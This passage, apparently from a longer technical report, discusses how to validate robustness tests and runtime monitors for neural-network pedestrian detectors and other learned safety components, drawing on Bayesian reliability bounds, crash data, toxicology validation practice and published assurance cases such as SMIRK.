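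Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the reviewer states only a goal *g* for the failure rate and a probability θ that the component meets it. The method then considers every set of prior probabilities that fits this statement and reports the lowest confidence that any of them would give. After *n* tests without a failure, the confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a limit *p*, where *p* is above *g*, is at least

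θ(1 − *g*)ⁿ / [θ(1 − *g*)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

The formula assumes the least helpful case, in which a component that meets the goal only just meets it, and one that misses the goal has a failure rate barely above the limit, which makes it as hard as possible to catch.

Suppose the carmaker wants to show that its detector fails in at most 1 in 100 encounters with pedestrians in fog. The carmaker now counts an encounter as a failure only if the detector finds the pedestrian in too few frames for the car to brake. The design goal was 1 in 10,000, and a reviewer was 90% confident beforehand that the detector met it. These figures are invented. The detector needs 76 encounters without a failure to reach 95% confidence, compared with 299 under the ordinary bound. If the reviewer had been only 10% confident, the detector would need 517.

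Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for driverless cars. If a reviewer is already 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, the car needs 69 million miles without a fatality, instead of 275 million, to show that it is at least as safe as they are. If the reviewer's prior confidence is 10%, it needs 476 million.

This makes the prior confidence very valuable, so a reviewer should ask where it came from. For conventional software, it can come from the record of similar products that passed similar checks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that for driverless cars it could come from simpler safety systems that don't depend on machine learning and that engineers can verify by established methods. A new pedestrian detector has no such record, and a good score in an unvalidated fog test would be a weak reason to start at 90% confidence. The method does prevent one kind of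 overclaiming, since no number of passed tests can support a limit stricter than the original goal.

Like the ordinary bound, the formula assumes that tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) relaxes this assumption by adding a second unknown, the probability that a test fails when the previous one failed.

The calculation also changes sharply after a failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that can fail either by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Until the monitor fails, the confidence is the same whether or not the log would record the type of failure. After one failure of known type, the confidence can drop to zero and stay there, however many tests the monitor then passes. This happens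 when the reviewer has set a minimum only for the total failure rate, which leaves open the possibility that a good monitor would almost never fail in that way. If the reviewer has a justified minimum for each type, the confidence can recover. A log that records only "failure" avoids the collapse, but the resulting confidence may be dangerously optimistic. The carmaker should therefore record whether the detector missed a pedestrian or caused the car to brake when nobody was there.

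### Doubt about the test puts a ceiling on confidence

The calculation so far assumes that test conditions resemble those in service. Zhao and colleagues also consider a maker that has tested a car in one city and wants to use it in another, where conditions may be worse. The same mathematics applies to a detector tested in artificial fog and intended for real fog.

The reviewer now also has to state the probability that the detector fails no more often in real fog than in artificial fog. Suppose this is 80%, and the reviewer is again 90% confident that the detector meets its goal in artificial fog. In the worst case, the 10% doubt about the detector and the 20% doubt about the test don't overlap, so the reviewer starts with 70% confidence that the detector meets its goal in real fog.

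Passing tests in artificial fog gradually removes the doubt about the detector but can't remove the doubt about the test. Confidence can therefore never exceed 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2), or about 78%:

| Failure-free encounters in artificial fog | Confidence in the claim about real fog |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70% |
| 100 | 75% |
| 390 | 77% |
| 1,000 | 76% |
| 10,000 | 56% |

Confidence peaks after about 390 failure-free encounters and then falls, because a very long run without failures is better evidence that the test is too easy than that the detector meets its goal. A detector that fails once in 10,000 encounters has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 without a failure. If artificial fog is so easy that the detector practically never fails in it, such a run is almost certain. A reviewer doesn't have to believe that the fog is that easy, but the stated evidence doesn't rule it out.

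Encounters in real fog remove the doubt. After the 390 encounters in artificial fog, 175 failure-free encounters in real fog would raise confidence to 95%. Under the ordinary bound, without the artificial-fog results or any prior confidence, the carmaker would need 299 such encounters.

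## What would validate the test itself?

No number of tests in artificial fog could raise the reviewer's confidence about real fog above 78%, because part of the doubt was about the test itself. Each carmaker could collect its own evidence from real fog for each detector. Or an industry body could validate the fog test once, giving everyone who used it afterwards a better warrant.

### How toxicologists validate a test

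Toxicologists use cell cultures and laboratory animals to predict whether chemicals will harm people or wildlife, and regulators have to decide which of those tests to trust. The *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance* (2005), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), sets out a formal procedure for making that decision. It groups the properties of a validated test under reliability and relevance. Reliability covers repeatability and reproducibility, including over time. Relevance means the test is predictive for a specific purpose and its users know its limitations.

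OECD wrote these principles for biological tests but notes that they may apply to other methods. They might translate to the artificial fog test like this:

| Requirement in toxicology | Equivalent for the fog test |
|---|---|
| A stated purpose, with limits | Predicts missed pedestrians in fog with visibility of 100 to 300 metres, not in snow |
| A detailed public protocol | Fixed fog densities, distances, scoring rules and pass mark |
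| Reproducible results | Several laboratories test the same detectors more than once |
| Reference chemicals with strong, moderate, weak and no effects | Detectors that range from very good to very bad in real fog |
| Coded samples | Laboratories don't know whose detector they are testing |
| Comparison with the species of concern | Comparison with real fog |
| Data open to expert review | Outsiders can examine every score and image |

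Regulators accept many older toxicology tests without formal validation because of their long record of use, which robustness tests for neural networks don't have. The validation procedure is also being revised, and according to ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods*, the new version will give clearer criteria for when a method is ready for validation.

### Repeat runs and independent laboratories

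Reliability is the easier half of validation to check. Before a full study, at least one outside laboratory tries the method. OECD warns that tests that work well in the laboratory that developed them may do worse elsewhere because of unnoticed limitations. In many cases, three or four laboratories are then enough to measure how much results vary, and the organisers should decide beforehand how much variation they will accept.

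Suppose four laboratories each write their own fog software from the same protocol, test the carmaker's retrained detector, and find that it detects 96%, 95%, 92% and 90% of pedestrians. With a pass mark of 95%, it passes in two laboratories and fails in two. The first laboratory could get 96% every time it repeated its test, so repetition alone wouldn't reveal the disagreement. The results might differ because the protocol specifies the visibility in metres but not the brightness of the fog.

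A new fog program could qualify by reproducing the accepted results on a reference set of detectors. The OECD has a similar shortcut for new tests that closely resemble a validated one. This would be better than sending every laboratory the same altered images. With identical images, scores would agree almost perfectly, but only because every laboratory used the same version of fog, which might be unrealistic.

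Realism can make a test less repeatable. *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, by Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues, describes a project that proposed more realistic pedestrian tests for Euro NCAP, Europe's car-safety rating programme. The project chose variations that test tracks could repeat and reproduce. Natural fog would not meet that requirement because it changes within minutes.

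### Why outcomes are hard to compare with scores

To show that the test is relevant, researchers need many detectors with different scores and a record of how each one performs in service. Crashes are the outcome people care about most, but there are too few for this comparison.

Suppose two groups of cars drive the same mileage, and the group whose detectors have the better fog score really has 25% fewer pedestrian crashes in fog. Researchers would need about 390 such crashes across the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. American drivers killed about 6,200 pedestrians in 2019 and injured around 76,000, according to IIHS. If 1% of those casualties happened in fog and the two groups made up 5% of cars on the road (both figures are invented), researchers would collect about 41 cases a year. Reaching 390 would take more than nine years,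 and by then the makers would have replaced both detectors.

Crash records also leave out the pedestrians whom a car avoided. Similarly, human data in toxicology seldom cover harmless chemicals, so toxicologists cannot use them to calculate how often a test raises a false alarm. When human data are insufficient, the OECD accepts animal data as the default reference. For the fog test, the next best reference after crashes is probably a large set of labelled recordings made in real fog.

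Confidentiality is easier to overcome. A carmaker knows which version of its detector was in each car, but may not want competitors to know how well it scored. Carmakers already pool sensitive data through the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety. CarExpert's *Yes this safety tech has really reduced car crashes* reports that the partnership's researchers analysed 98 million vehicles from makers including Ford, Honda and Toyota, and 21.2 million police-reported crashes. They found that automatic braking more than halved front-to-rear crashes in near-new vehicles. A similar arrangement could link robustness scores to crashes without publishing either for a named model.

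### Pedestrian braking: the closest real example

Pedestrian braking has both published tests and crash records. Cicchino (2022), in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, found the 27% reduction that IIHS reported. She studied models on which the system was optional, so she could compare otherwise identical cars with and without it. One of her methods counted pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle year. The other compared pedestrian crashes with a type of crash that the system can't affect, which allows for differences in how much people drive. For example, if cars without the system have 100 pedestrian crashes for every 1,000 unaffected ones, and cars with it have 75, the system appears to prevent a quarter of pedestrian crashes. The two methods gave similar results.

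For nearly 650 of the crashes, IIHS had enough detail to separate the conditions:

| Condition | Odds of a pedestrian crash with the system |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% lower |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with artificial light | 33% lower |
| Night, without street lighting | No difference |
| Speed limit of 25 mph or less | 32% lower |
| Speed limit of 30 to 35 mph | 34% lower |
| Speed limit of 50 mph or more | No difference |
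| Car turning | No difference |

Some rows include so few crashes that a finding of "no difference" could miss a small benefit. Still, the pattern exposed a gap in the institute's test, which it ran only in daylight. Its engineers then ran the same test in the dark on eight small SUVs. Among the seven that did not rely on radar alone, performance generally fell enough to take a car from the top rating to the second with high beams, and to the third with low beams.

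The institute began publishing night ratings later that year. Twelve vehicles in the first batch earned the lowest rating or no credit, and eight of those had one of the two highest daytime ratings, according to IIHS. A buyer who relied on the daytime rating would have misjudged how these cars behaved at night, when most pedestrian deaths occur.

Cicchino compared cars with and without the system, not cars with high and low ratings. Showing that a better score means fewer crashes would require comparing cars by rating, as researchers did for the side-impact ratings. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for pedestrian braking, although there are plenty of test results. *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* (Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues, 2024) reports 5,894 usable trials from 212 vehicles.

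A test can also become so easy that it can no longer be validated. IIHS stopped its original test of braking for other vehicles at the end of 2022 because every car it tested was earning the top rating. Identical scores can't explain why some cars crash more than others. The replacement test runs at 31 to 43 mph instead of 12 and 25, and IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* lists cars with ratings from good to poor, so ratings can again be compared with crash rates.

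### Dummies, clothing and tuning to the test

The reflective-clothing trials show how much a result can depend on a detail that the standard test holds fixed. Kidd and Spivey ran 167 trials on three cars. The Subaru hit the dummy in 2% of its trials, the Honda in 84% and the Mazda in 88%. When the dummy wore black clothes with reflective strips at the joints, neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed down, whatever the street lighting. Both did better in some conditions when the dummy wore plain black.

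In AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), the clothing trial gave mixed results only at night. By day, the full fluorescent and reflective outfit that American road workers wear never made any of the four cars perform worse. The two studies used different outfits, so their results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that one dummy in one set of clothes doesn't represent pedestrians well.

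Kidd and Spivey add that the official specifications for dummies may encourage developers to design narrowly for them. This can happen without cheating, because developers measure their progress against the dummy. Euro NCAP had a similar worry about the standard target that represents a car. Fleet.ie's *Euro NCAP reveals fatal flaws in trailer underrun safety* reports that Euro NCAP drove cars towards this target and real commercial trailers, and found that some older systems had trouble identifying stationary trucks and trailers.

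Euro NCAP now varies more of the scene in its tests. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2025) has an appendix on "robustness layers", which are changes to a standard scenario, such as street furniture around the dummy. According to Petersson and colleagues, each test in 2026 changes only one layer, so combinations are not yet tested. A typical scene is also hard to choose. In their data, among crashes in which the pedestrian walked straight across the car's path, 72% happened in daylight in a German database, but only 48% in a Swedish insurer's.

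### The American braking rule

In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, issued FMVSS 127, a rule that requires new light vehicles to brake automatically for pedestrians. Cars must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake for them at up to 45 mph, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. NHTSA estimated that the whole rule, which also covers braking for other vehicles, would save at least 360 lives a year. That estimate also needs a warrant, because it depends on the assumption that cars that stop for dummies on a track will stop for people on the road.

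The test has already needed a correction. Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) records an error in the scenario where something blocks the view of a crossing pedestrian. A trade association challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the court paused the case while the government reviewed the rule.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the automatic emergency braking deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that current systems struggled in the agency's tests at high speed and in low light. Land Line's *NHTSA* quotes the agency's concern that carmakers might be unable to certify, and therefore sell, some vehicles. The proposal would also clarify how far test speeds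 may vary, according to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*. Despite that headline, the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts a final rule.

Once every new car has pedestrian braking, researchers will no longer be able to compare new cars with and without it. They will have to compare cars by test score, so detailed public results will be more useful than a list of cars that passed. Those results may be slow to arrive, because NHTSA (2025) postponed changes to the driver-assistance tests in its rating programme until model year 2027.

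### The detector is only part of the car

The fog test scores one neural network, but crash records and track tests describe whole cars. In the institute's night trial, the Volkswagen, which used radar without a camera, did about as well in the dark as in daylight, but it was the worst of the eight cars by day. The two cars with cameras and no radar did about as well at night as three that had both. Good headlights didn't reliably help either. Because the rest of the car varies this much, a network's score could be accurate and still predict crashes poorly.

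Even a large improvement in the network may not change the outcome. Suppose a car takes half a second to react and then brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared. It needs about 13 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 35 metres from 45 mph. A detector that finds pedestrians at 20 metres and one that finds them at 40 would both prevent the crash at 25 mph, so their crash records would differ only at higher speeds.

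Researchers can isolate the network by replaying recordings. Petersson and colleagues' cases include 33 crashes of Volvos equipped to detect pedestrians, with camera images from just before each crash. If the detector finds the pedestrian in good time when run on such images, the fault was probably elsewhere, perhaps in the software that decides when to brake. A carmaker could also compare crash rates before and after an update that changed only the detector, though it would need a very large fleet to see an effect.

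### Validating a simulator

Adding artificial fog to a photograph is a simple simulation. Carmakers also simulate whole journeys, in which a virtual car drives towards a virtual pedestrian, and these simulations need validation too. The direct method is to run the same scenarios in software and on a track, with matching speeds, positions, clothing and light, and compare the results at three levels.

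Engineers first compare the sensor images, for instance how quickly contrast fades with distance. This helps them find faults in the simulator, but how noticeable a difference is to people may not match how much it affects the network. Engineers therefore also compare the component's output, such as the distance at which the detector first finds the pedestrian. Finally, they compare vehicle behaviour, such as whether the car stops and how fast it is going if it doesn't.

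A simulated car can match the real car's overall behaviour by coincidence. Suppose it detects the pedestrian five metres too early but needs five metres too many to brake. The errors cancel and it stops in the right place, but it would stop in the wrong place on a wet road or at another speed.

Averages can mislead in a similar way. Here are invented results for 200 scenes that engineers recorded in real fog and then rebuilt in a simulator:

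| | Found in real fog | Missed in real fog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in simulation | 162 | 18 | 180 |
| Missed in simulation | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 178 | 22 | 200 |

The detection rates are close, at 90% in simulation and 89% in reality, but they don't show whether the detector misses the same pedestrians in both. It missed 22 pedestrians in real fog, and the simulation predicted only 4 of those misses, when chance alone would give about 2. The carmaker could use this simulator to estimate the overall miss rate for a similar mix of scenes, but not to find out which scenes are dangerous. The estimate could be badly wrong for a different mix.

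Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported in November 2026 on ISO/PAS 34506:2026, which gives carmakers the first international scheme for qualifying virtual test environments. The scheme covers how well the simulator performs, how its developers built it, and how testers use it. How they use it matters because a simulator that works well for dry roads in daylight may be useless for fog.

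The scheme can support the evidence that manufacturers submit under UN Regulation 185, but it doesn't replace that regulation's requirements. It mainly covers automated driving, but its principles are meant to apply to ships and aircraft too, so the maker of a braking aid could reasonably use them. The scheme is also very new, and someone still has to check whether simulators that qualify under it predict track and road results better than those that don't.

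### A study that an industry body could run

A minimum validation study of the fog test might look like this. The numbers are suggestions.

1. The body states what the test should predict, here the share of pedestrians that a detector misses in urban fog with visibility of 100 to 300 metres. It publishes the protocol, and the results that would count as failure, before anyone collects data. The people in charge have no financial interest in the outcome.
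2. It recruits 20 detectors from several makers, including old versions and some weak ones, so that the scores differ. It leaves out any detector whose developers trained it with the test's own fog software.
3. Four laboratories test every detector three times, under code names.
4. A separate team records 1,000 encounters with pedestrians in real fog, at several sites and on at least 30 different days. The pedestrians wear varied clothes, including reflective ones. Instruments log their positions, so the labels don't depend on what somebody can make out in the picture.
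5. The team runs all 20 detectors on those encounters, using each detector's own type of camera where possible, and compares the results with the laboratory scores.

Twenty detectors is close to the minimum. If the correlation between test scores and real results were 0.8, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.92. With only eight detectors, the range would be 0.22 to 0.96, too wide to distinguish a nearly useless test from an excellent one. With a thousand encounters, a detector's 5% miss rate would have a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, or more if encounters on the same day tend to have the same result.

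The study should be able to embarrass the test. The body could agree in advance that any of these results counts against it:

- The laboratories disagree about whether a detector passes, for more than 2 of the 20 detectors.
- Scores on clear photographs predict misses in real fog as well as the fog scores do. The fog test would then add nothing, which is roughly what Taori and colleagues found for artificial corruptions and natural changes in image classifiers.
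- More than one of the detectors that pass turns out to miss clearly more than 5% of pedestrians in real fog.
- The ranking changes substantially when the laboratories switch to a second fog program.

These failures have different remedies. If the laboratories disagree, the body can tighten the protocol and try again. If the ranking is right but every detector's miss rate is three points higher in real fog than in the test, the body can raise the pass mark by three points. If the fog scores predict performance in real fog no better than the clear-weather scores do, a stricter pass mark won't help, and the body should withdraw the test.

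## Can the system be built so that less depends on the test?

A carmaker whose fog test has not been validated can still design the car so that a mistake by the detector does less harm. The test then only has to support a weaker claim.

Suppose the detector misses 1 in 100 pedestrians, and a separate monitor catches 90% of those misses in time for the car to respond safely. Uncaught misses then happen in 1% × 10% of encounters, or 1 in 1,000. If that is the target for the car, the developer only has to show that the detector misses no more than 1 in 100. At 95% confidence, this takes 299 encounters without a miss instead of 2,995.

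The saving depends on the 90%. Suppose 80 of every 100 misses happen in fog, where the monitor struggles too and notices only 40% of them. It still notices 90% of the 20 misses in clear weather. Altogether it notices 32 + 18 = 50 of the 100, so unnoticed misses happen in 1 in 200 encounters, five times the target. A developer who had tested the monitor only in clear weather would have reported 90%. (All these figures are invented.)

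Measuring the monitor's 90% detection rate also takes a lot of testing. The developer needs about 10,000 encounters to observe 100 misses by the detector, and if the monitor notices 90 of them, its true rate could still be as low as 84%. With that many encounters, the developer could have tested the detector and monitor together. The design saves the most work when engineers can establish what the second component does in some other way, such as by proof.

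### A verified backup

The simplex architecture includes a backup controller simple enough to verify by conventional methods. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three components: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the safe controller doesn't have to do the same job as the high-performance one. A learned autopilot might fly a drone along an efficient delivery route, while its backup can only climb and circle.

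ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) covers this approach in aviation and was written with drones in mind. It gives the example of automatic ground-collision avoidance, which the US Air Force has fitted to F-16 fighters. The unverified component is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. The system lets the pilot fly until the aircraft is about to hit the ground. An autopilot then takes over, steers clear of the terrain and hands control back.

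Designers set an outer limit that the aircraft must never cross and an inner threshold at which the backup takes over. The gap between them must allow for every delay, from sensing the problem to completing the recovery. Designers must also work out which situations the monitor can recognise and which the backup can handle. The system is protected only in situations that meet both conditions, and ASTM requires designers to keep it within those situations.

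For a car, the overlap might amount to a speed limit. Suppose a conventional detector reliably finds people up to 25 metres away. With a half-second reaction and hard braking, as before, the car can stop within that distance at speeds up to about 36 mph. At higher speeds, the backup would still detect the person, but too late for the car to stop, so the safety claim would again depend on the network.

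In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tried a backup of this kind in a driving simulator. They paired a learned driving system with a conventional lidar algorithm guaranteed to detect any obstacle tall enough for its distance. They made the learned system ignore a stationary obstacle in its lane. The car hit the obstacle in all ten runs without the backup, and never with it.

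The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and obstacles stay still, although it also holds for obstacles moving away from the car. Bansal and colleagues describe crossing traffic as an open problem. The backup would cover a pedestrian standing in the road but not one stepping off the kerb, so a carmaker would still need other evidence for much of what a pedestrian detector does.

### ACAS Xu: a network with a safety net

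ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones and similar aircraft. It looks up each encounter in large tables, which tell the aircraft to carry on or to turn gently or sharply to the left or right. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tables need at least 4 gigabytes of memory, while current avionics offer a few hundred megabytes. A neural network can store roughly the same advice in much less space, but its advice sometimes differs from theirs, and a wrong turn could take the aircraft towards another aircraft.

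Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, combine a network with the part of the tables that it gets wrong:

1. Engineers train the network on all the table entries. Overfitting is welcome here, because the network has to reproduce the table and not generalise from it.
2. They divide the possible encounters into boxes, each covering a small range of distances, angles and headings.
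3. For each box, proving software checks that any advice the network could give there is also advice that the table gives there.
4. If the software can't prove this, the engineers store the table entries for that box. The stored entries form the safety net.
5. In flight, a checking module looks for the current encounter among the stored boxes. If it finds a match, the aircraft follows the table, and otherwise it follows the network.

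An inconclusive proof therefore takes some extra memory but doesn't reduce safety. The two networks that Damour and colleagues selected agreed with the table about 95% of the time. That rate would be alarming in a collision-avoidance system that relied on the networks alone, but here it mainly affects how much of the table the engineers have to store.

The demonstration was limited to 304,000 boxes, with both aircraft at fixed speeds and already too close in height. Christensen and colleagues have since built safety nets for simplified horizontal and vertical systems, across a range of times to closest approach. Their networks matched 99.65% of the horizontal table and 97.77% of the vertical one, and the complete systems took up about 5 and 223 megabytes.

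However, they checked the networks only at the table's grid points, not throughout each box. In flight, their system rounds each encounter to the nearest grid point, while the original tables interpolate, so the two could give different advice between grid points. They estimate that the full ACAS Xu would have over 20,000 times as many points for each network.

The argument also depends on the table being correct. Damour and colleagues treat an error in the table as a possible defeater, even though the table comes from an accepted standard, and compare the hybrid with the original system in simulated encounters.

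A carmaker can't copy this design for its pedestrian detector, because no table gives the right answer for every possible photograph of a street. It could use the design later in the system, for a network that calculates how hard to brake from the pedestrian's distance and the car's speed.

### Monitors that reject inputs

The carmaker could give the camera network an out-of-domain detector, which rejects pictures that differ too much from the network's training pictures. One common kind records the network's internal activity on those pictures. In service, it measures how far the activity for a new picture is from the nearest recorded examples, and rejects the picture if the distance is too large.

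*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested how well monitors catch an object detector's failures to find people. Without a monitor, a widely used detector found 64.3% of the people in a standard collection of photographs. The researchers then added monitors, each set to reject about 5% of the pictures that the detector had handled correctly. With three standard out-of-domain detectors, which flag unfamiliar pictures, the share of people found in the accepted pictures rose only to about 65%. The test pictures resembled the training pictures, so most of the misses happened in familiar kinds of scenes.

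A monitor that the researchers trained specifically to predict missed people raised the share of people detected in accepted pictures to 84.5%. In rain, snow or fog, the share was only 71.4%, so the proportion of people missed nearly doubled, from 15.5% to 28.6%. The detector and the monitor both contributed to this increase, and the car's safety depends on their combined performance.

### What false alarms cost

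A monitor can catch almost every missed detection if it raises the alarm often enough. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) measured this trade-off on recordings of real driving. Its monitor is designed to flag frames in which a lidar detector has missed at least one road user within 50 metres in the corridor ahead.

| Frames with a miss that the monitor caught | Good frames with a false alarm |
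|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

The detector missed at least one person or object in 918 of the 6,019 test frames. At the 90% setting, the monitor would raise about 4,100 alarms, about 3,300 of them false. A car that braked or handed over to the driver at each alarm would be unusable. Yatbaz and colleagues deliberately kept the monitor simple and offer it as a warning signal that takes little compute, not as a safety mechanism on its own. A monitor based on the detector's confidence did worse than chance, probably because frames with a miss tended to contain more objects, including some that the detector identified with high confidence.

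Needless braking can cause a rear-end crash, and drivers may switch off a system that keeps interrupting them. In Bansal and colleagues' simulation, an earlier version of the backup also braked for obstacles in the next lane, and the car finished 1 route in 10. A new version used the learned system's lane detection to react less strongly to them, and the car finished 7 in 10.

Developers can also reduce false alarms by making a monitor wait for more evidence before it raises one. But *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) explains that stricter control of false alarms often means slower detection. At 36 mph, a car travels another eight metres during a half-second delay.

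Monitors that check explicit rules may raise fewer false alarms. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tested a monitor whose rule required a simulated pedestrian detector to report anyone within 30 metres with high confidence in at least 90% of frames. The detector broke this rule in 31 of 100 difficult scenarios, and the monitor caught 29 of the 31 violations. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, although the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%.

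In the other two scenarios, the detector had labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. Yang and Wang suggest a new rule against this, but as written it requires information that a monitor in a car wouldn't have: whether the object really is a pedestrian. The monitor would also have nothing to check if the detector missed the pedestrian entirely.

### Independent sensors

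A carmaker can also add a second sensor that works on a different physical principle, such as radar alongside a camera. Suppose each sensor misses 1 pedestrian in 100, and the car brakes if either detects someone. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000. However, the car also brakes for either sensor's false detections. If it brakes only when both sensors detect someone, it has fewer false alarms but misses nearly 2 pedestrians in 100.

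Shared conditions can undo most of the benefit, even if the sensors have no parts in common. Suppose 5% of encounters happen in fog, where each sensor misses 15% of pedestrians, and each misses 0.25% in clear weather. Each sensor still misses about 1 in 100 overall. Even if their misses are independent within fog and within clear weather, both miss the same pedestrian in about 1 in 880 encounters, which is 11 times the rate that simple multiplication gives. (These figures are invented. Radar should suffer less than a camera in fog, which is a good reason to choose it.)

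Experience with conventional systems suggests that engineers shouldn't assume redundant components fail independently. *GURU* (2026) reports that the main common-cause concern in digital control systems for nuclear plants is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs, but those can share faults too. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written separately from the same specification. Across a million test inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

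Direct evidence on car sensors is harder to find. The small IIHS night trial gave no sign that adding radar to a camera helped.

An argument for independence can start by tracing what the channels share, such as a power supply, a dirty windscreen, training data or software that prepares the inputs. Bansal and colleagues prove that their guarantee fails if the backup uses the output of a learned function that also feeds the detector it protects, because one fault can then make both fail. They allow the backup to use lane detection because it doesn't feed the obstacle detector. But lane and obstacle detection use the same sensor data, so glare could still disrupt both at once, and the guarantee doesn't cover such double failures.

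The carmaker also needs to run both channels on the same encounters and count how often both fail, especially in fog and at night. It can save effort by collecting cases where the camera missed a pedestrian and checking how often the radar found them. If the radar normally finds 99% of pedestrians but only 60% of those the camera missed, the carmaker should use 60% in its calculation.

### The monitor's own assurance case

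ASTM requires designers to assure the monitor, the switch and the backup to the level required by the aircraft's safety assessment. It also warns them not to use these parts to make up for a badly designed main component. If the monitor is a neural network, the developer again has to explain why its test results should predict what it does on the road. Adding another learned monitor to watch it would raise the same problem.

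One of the defence templates by Bloomfield and colleagues covers a monitor around a learned sensor. It has separate guards for the environment, the component's health and its behaviour, and the developer has to justify why those guards together are enough. For the pedestrian detector, the environmental guard could be a visibility sensor. Engineers could test it against instruments in real fog without defining what a pedestrian looks like.

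A learned monitor also depends on the particular detector it watches. The monitors built by Zimmermann and colleagues and by Yatbaz and colleagues read the detector's internal activity and were trained to recognize failures using one frozen version of it. If the carmaker retrained its detector to handle fog better, it would also have to retest the monitor, and probably retrain it.

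## What do published assurance cases for learned components show?

Companies rarely publish full assurance cases, partly because they fear liability. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published what they believe is the first complete and open case for a learned component in a driver-assistance system. Because their industrial partners were reluctant to be named in anything that might suggest liability, the researchers removed most of the record of who contributed what.

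SMIRK and four other publications give enough detail for an outsider to check at least part of the argument. Most are research demonstrations, and none includes data on how the component performed in service. They can't show what a typical company's case looks like, or whether products with better cases cause fewer accidents.

### A pedestrian detector in a simulator

SMIRK is a pedestrian-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. A radar detects objects ahead. If the car would reach one within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network, the anomaly detector, compares that part of the image with the training images, and the car brakes only if they are similar enough. The anomaly detector is meant to prevent needless braking, which can kill people and which the driver cannot stop.

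Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, and their top claim is that the pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements within its operational domain. That domain is limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of about 43 mph, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at a constant speed. Robustness here means handling pedestrians of different sizes, postures and appearance, so the case includes no tests with added noise or weather.

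A separate company tested the component on 208,884 simulated images. The people in them were a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker, none of whom appeared in the training images.

| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
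| False detections per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

(The detection rates in the first row are slightly too low, because Borg and colleagues divided by all the images, including those with nobody in them. Counting only images with a pedestrian gives 98% for the complete component.)

At 2.3%, the complete component fails the last requirement as written, which allows only 1%. Borg and colleagues recorded a pass because they compared the result with a limit of 3%. One of the two limits may be a misprint, and whether the component passes depends on which limit is correct.

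### The missing road worker

The anomaly detector cut false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, as intended, but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. The road worker accounted for 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses. His miss rate rose from 0.08% to 3.8%, while the woman's hardly changed. The training images showed only people in casual and business clothes, so the anomaly detector probably flagged his work clothes as anomalous.

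A wrong rejection by the anomaly detector also matters more than an ordinary missed frame, because SMIRK then keeps treating the object as an anomaly whatever later images show. The overall miss rate of 3.2% does not account for this difference.

The researchers then tested the whole car in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, four of them with the road worker. They chose these from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions appeared at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one collision, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 36 mph, which had barely slowed when it hit them. Neither collision violates the top-level requirement, which is to start braking when a collision is imminent, not to avoid it.

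Even if the 25 scenarios had been a random sample of encounters in service, they would show only, with 95% confidence, that SMIRK fails to brake in fewer than about 11% of such encounters.

### Where SMIRK's limits came from

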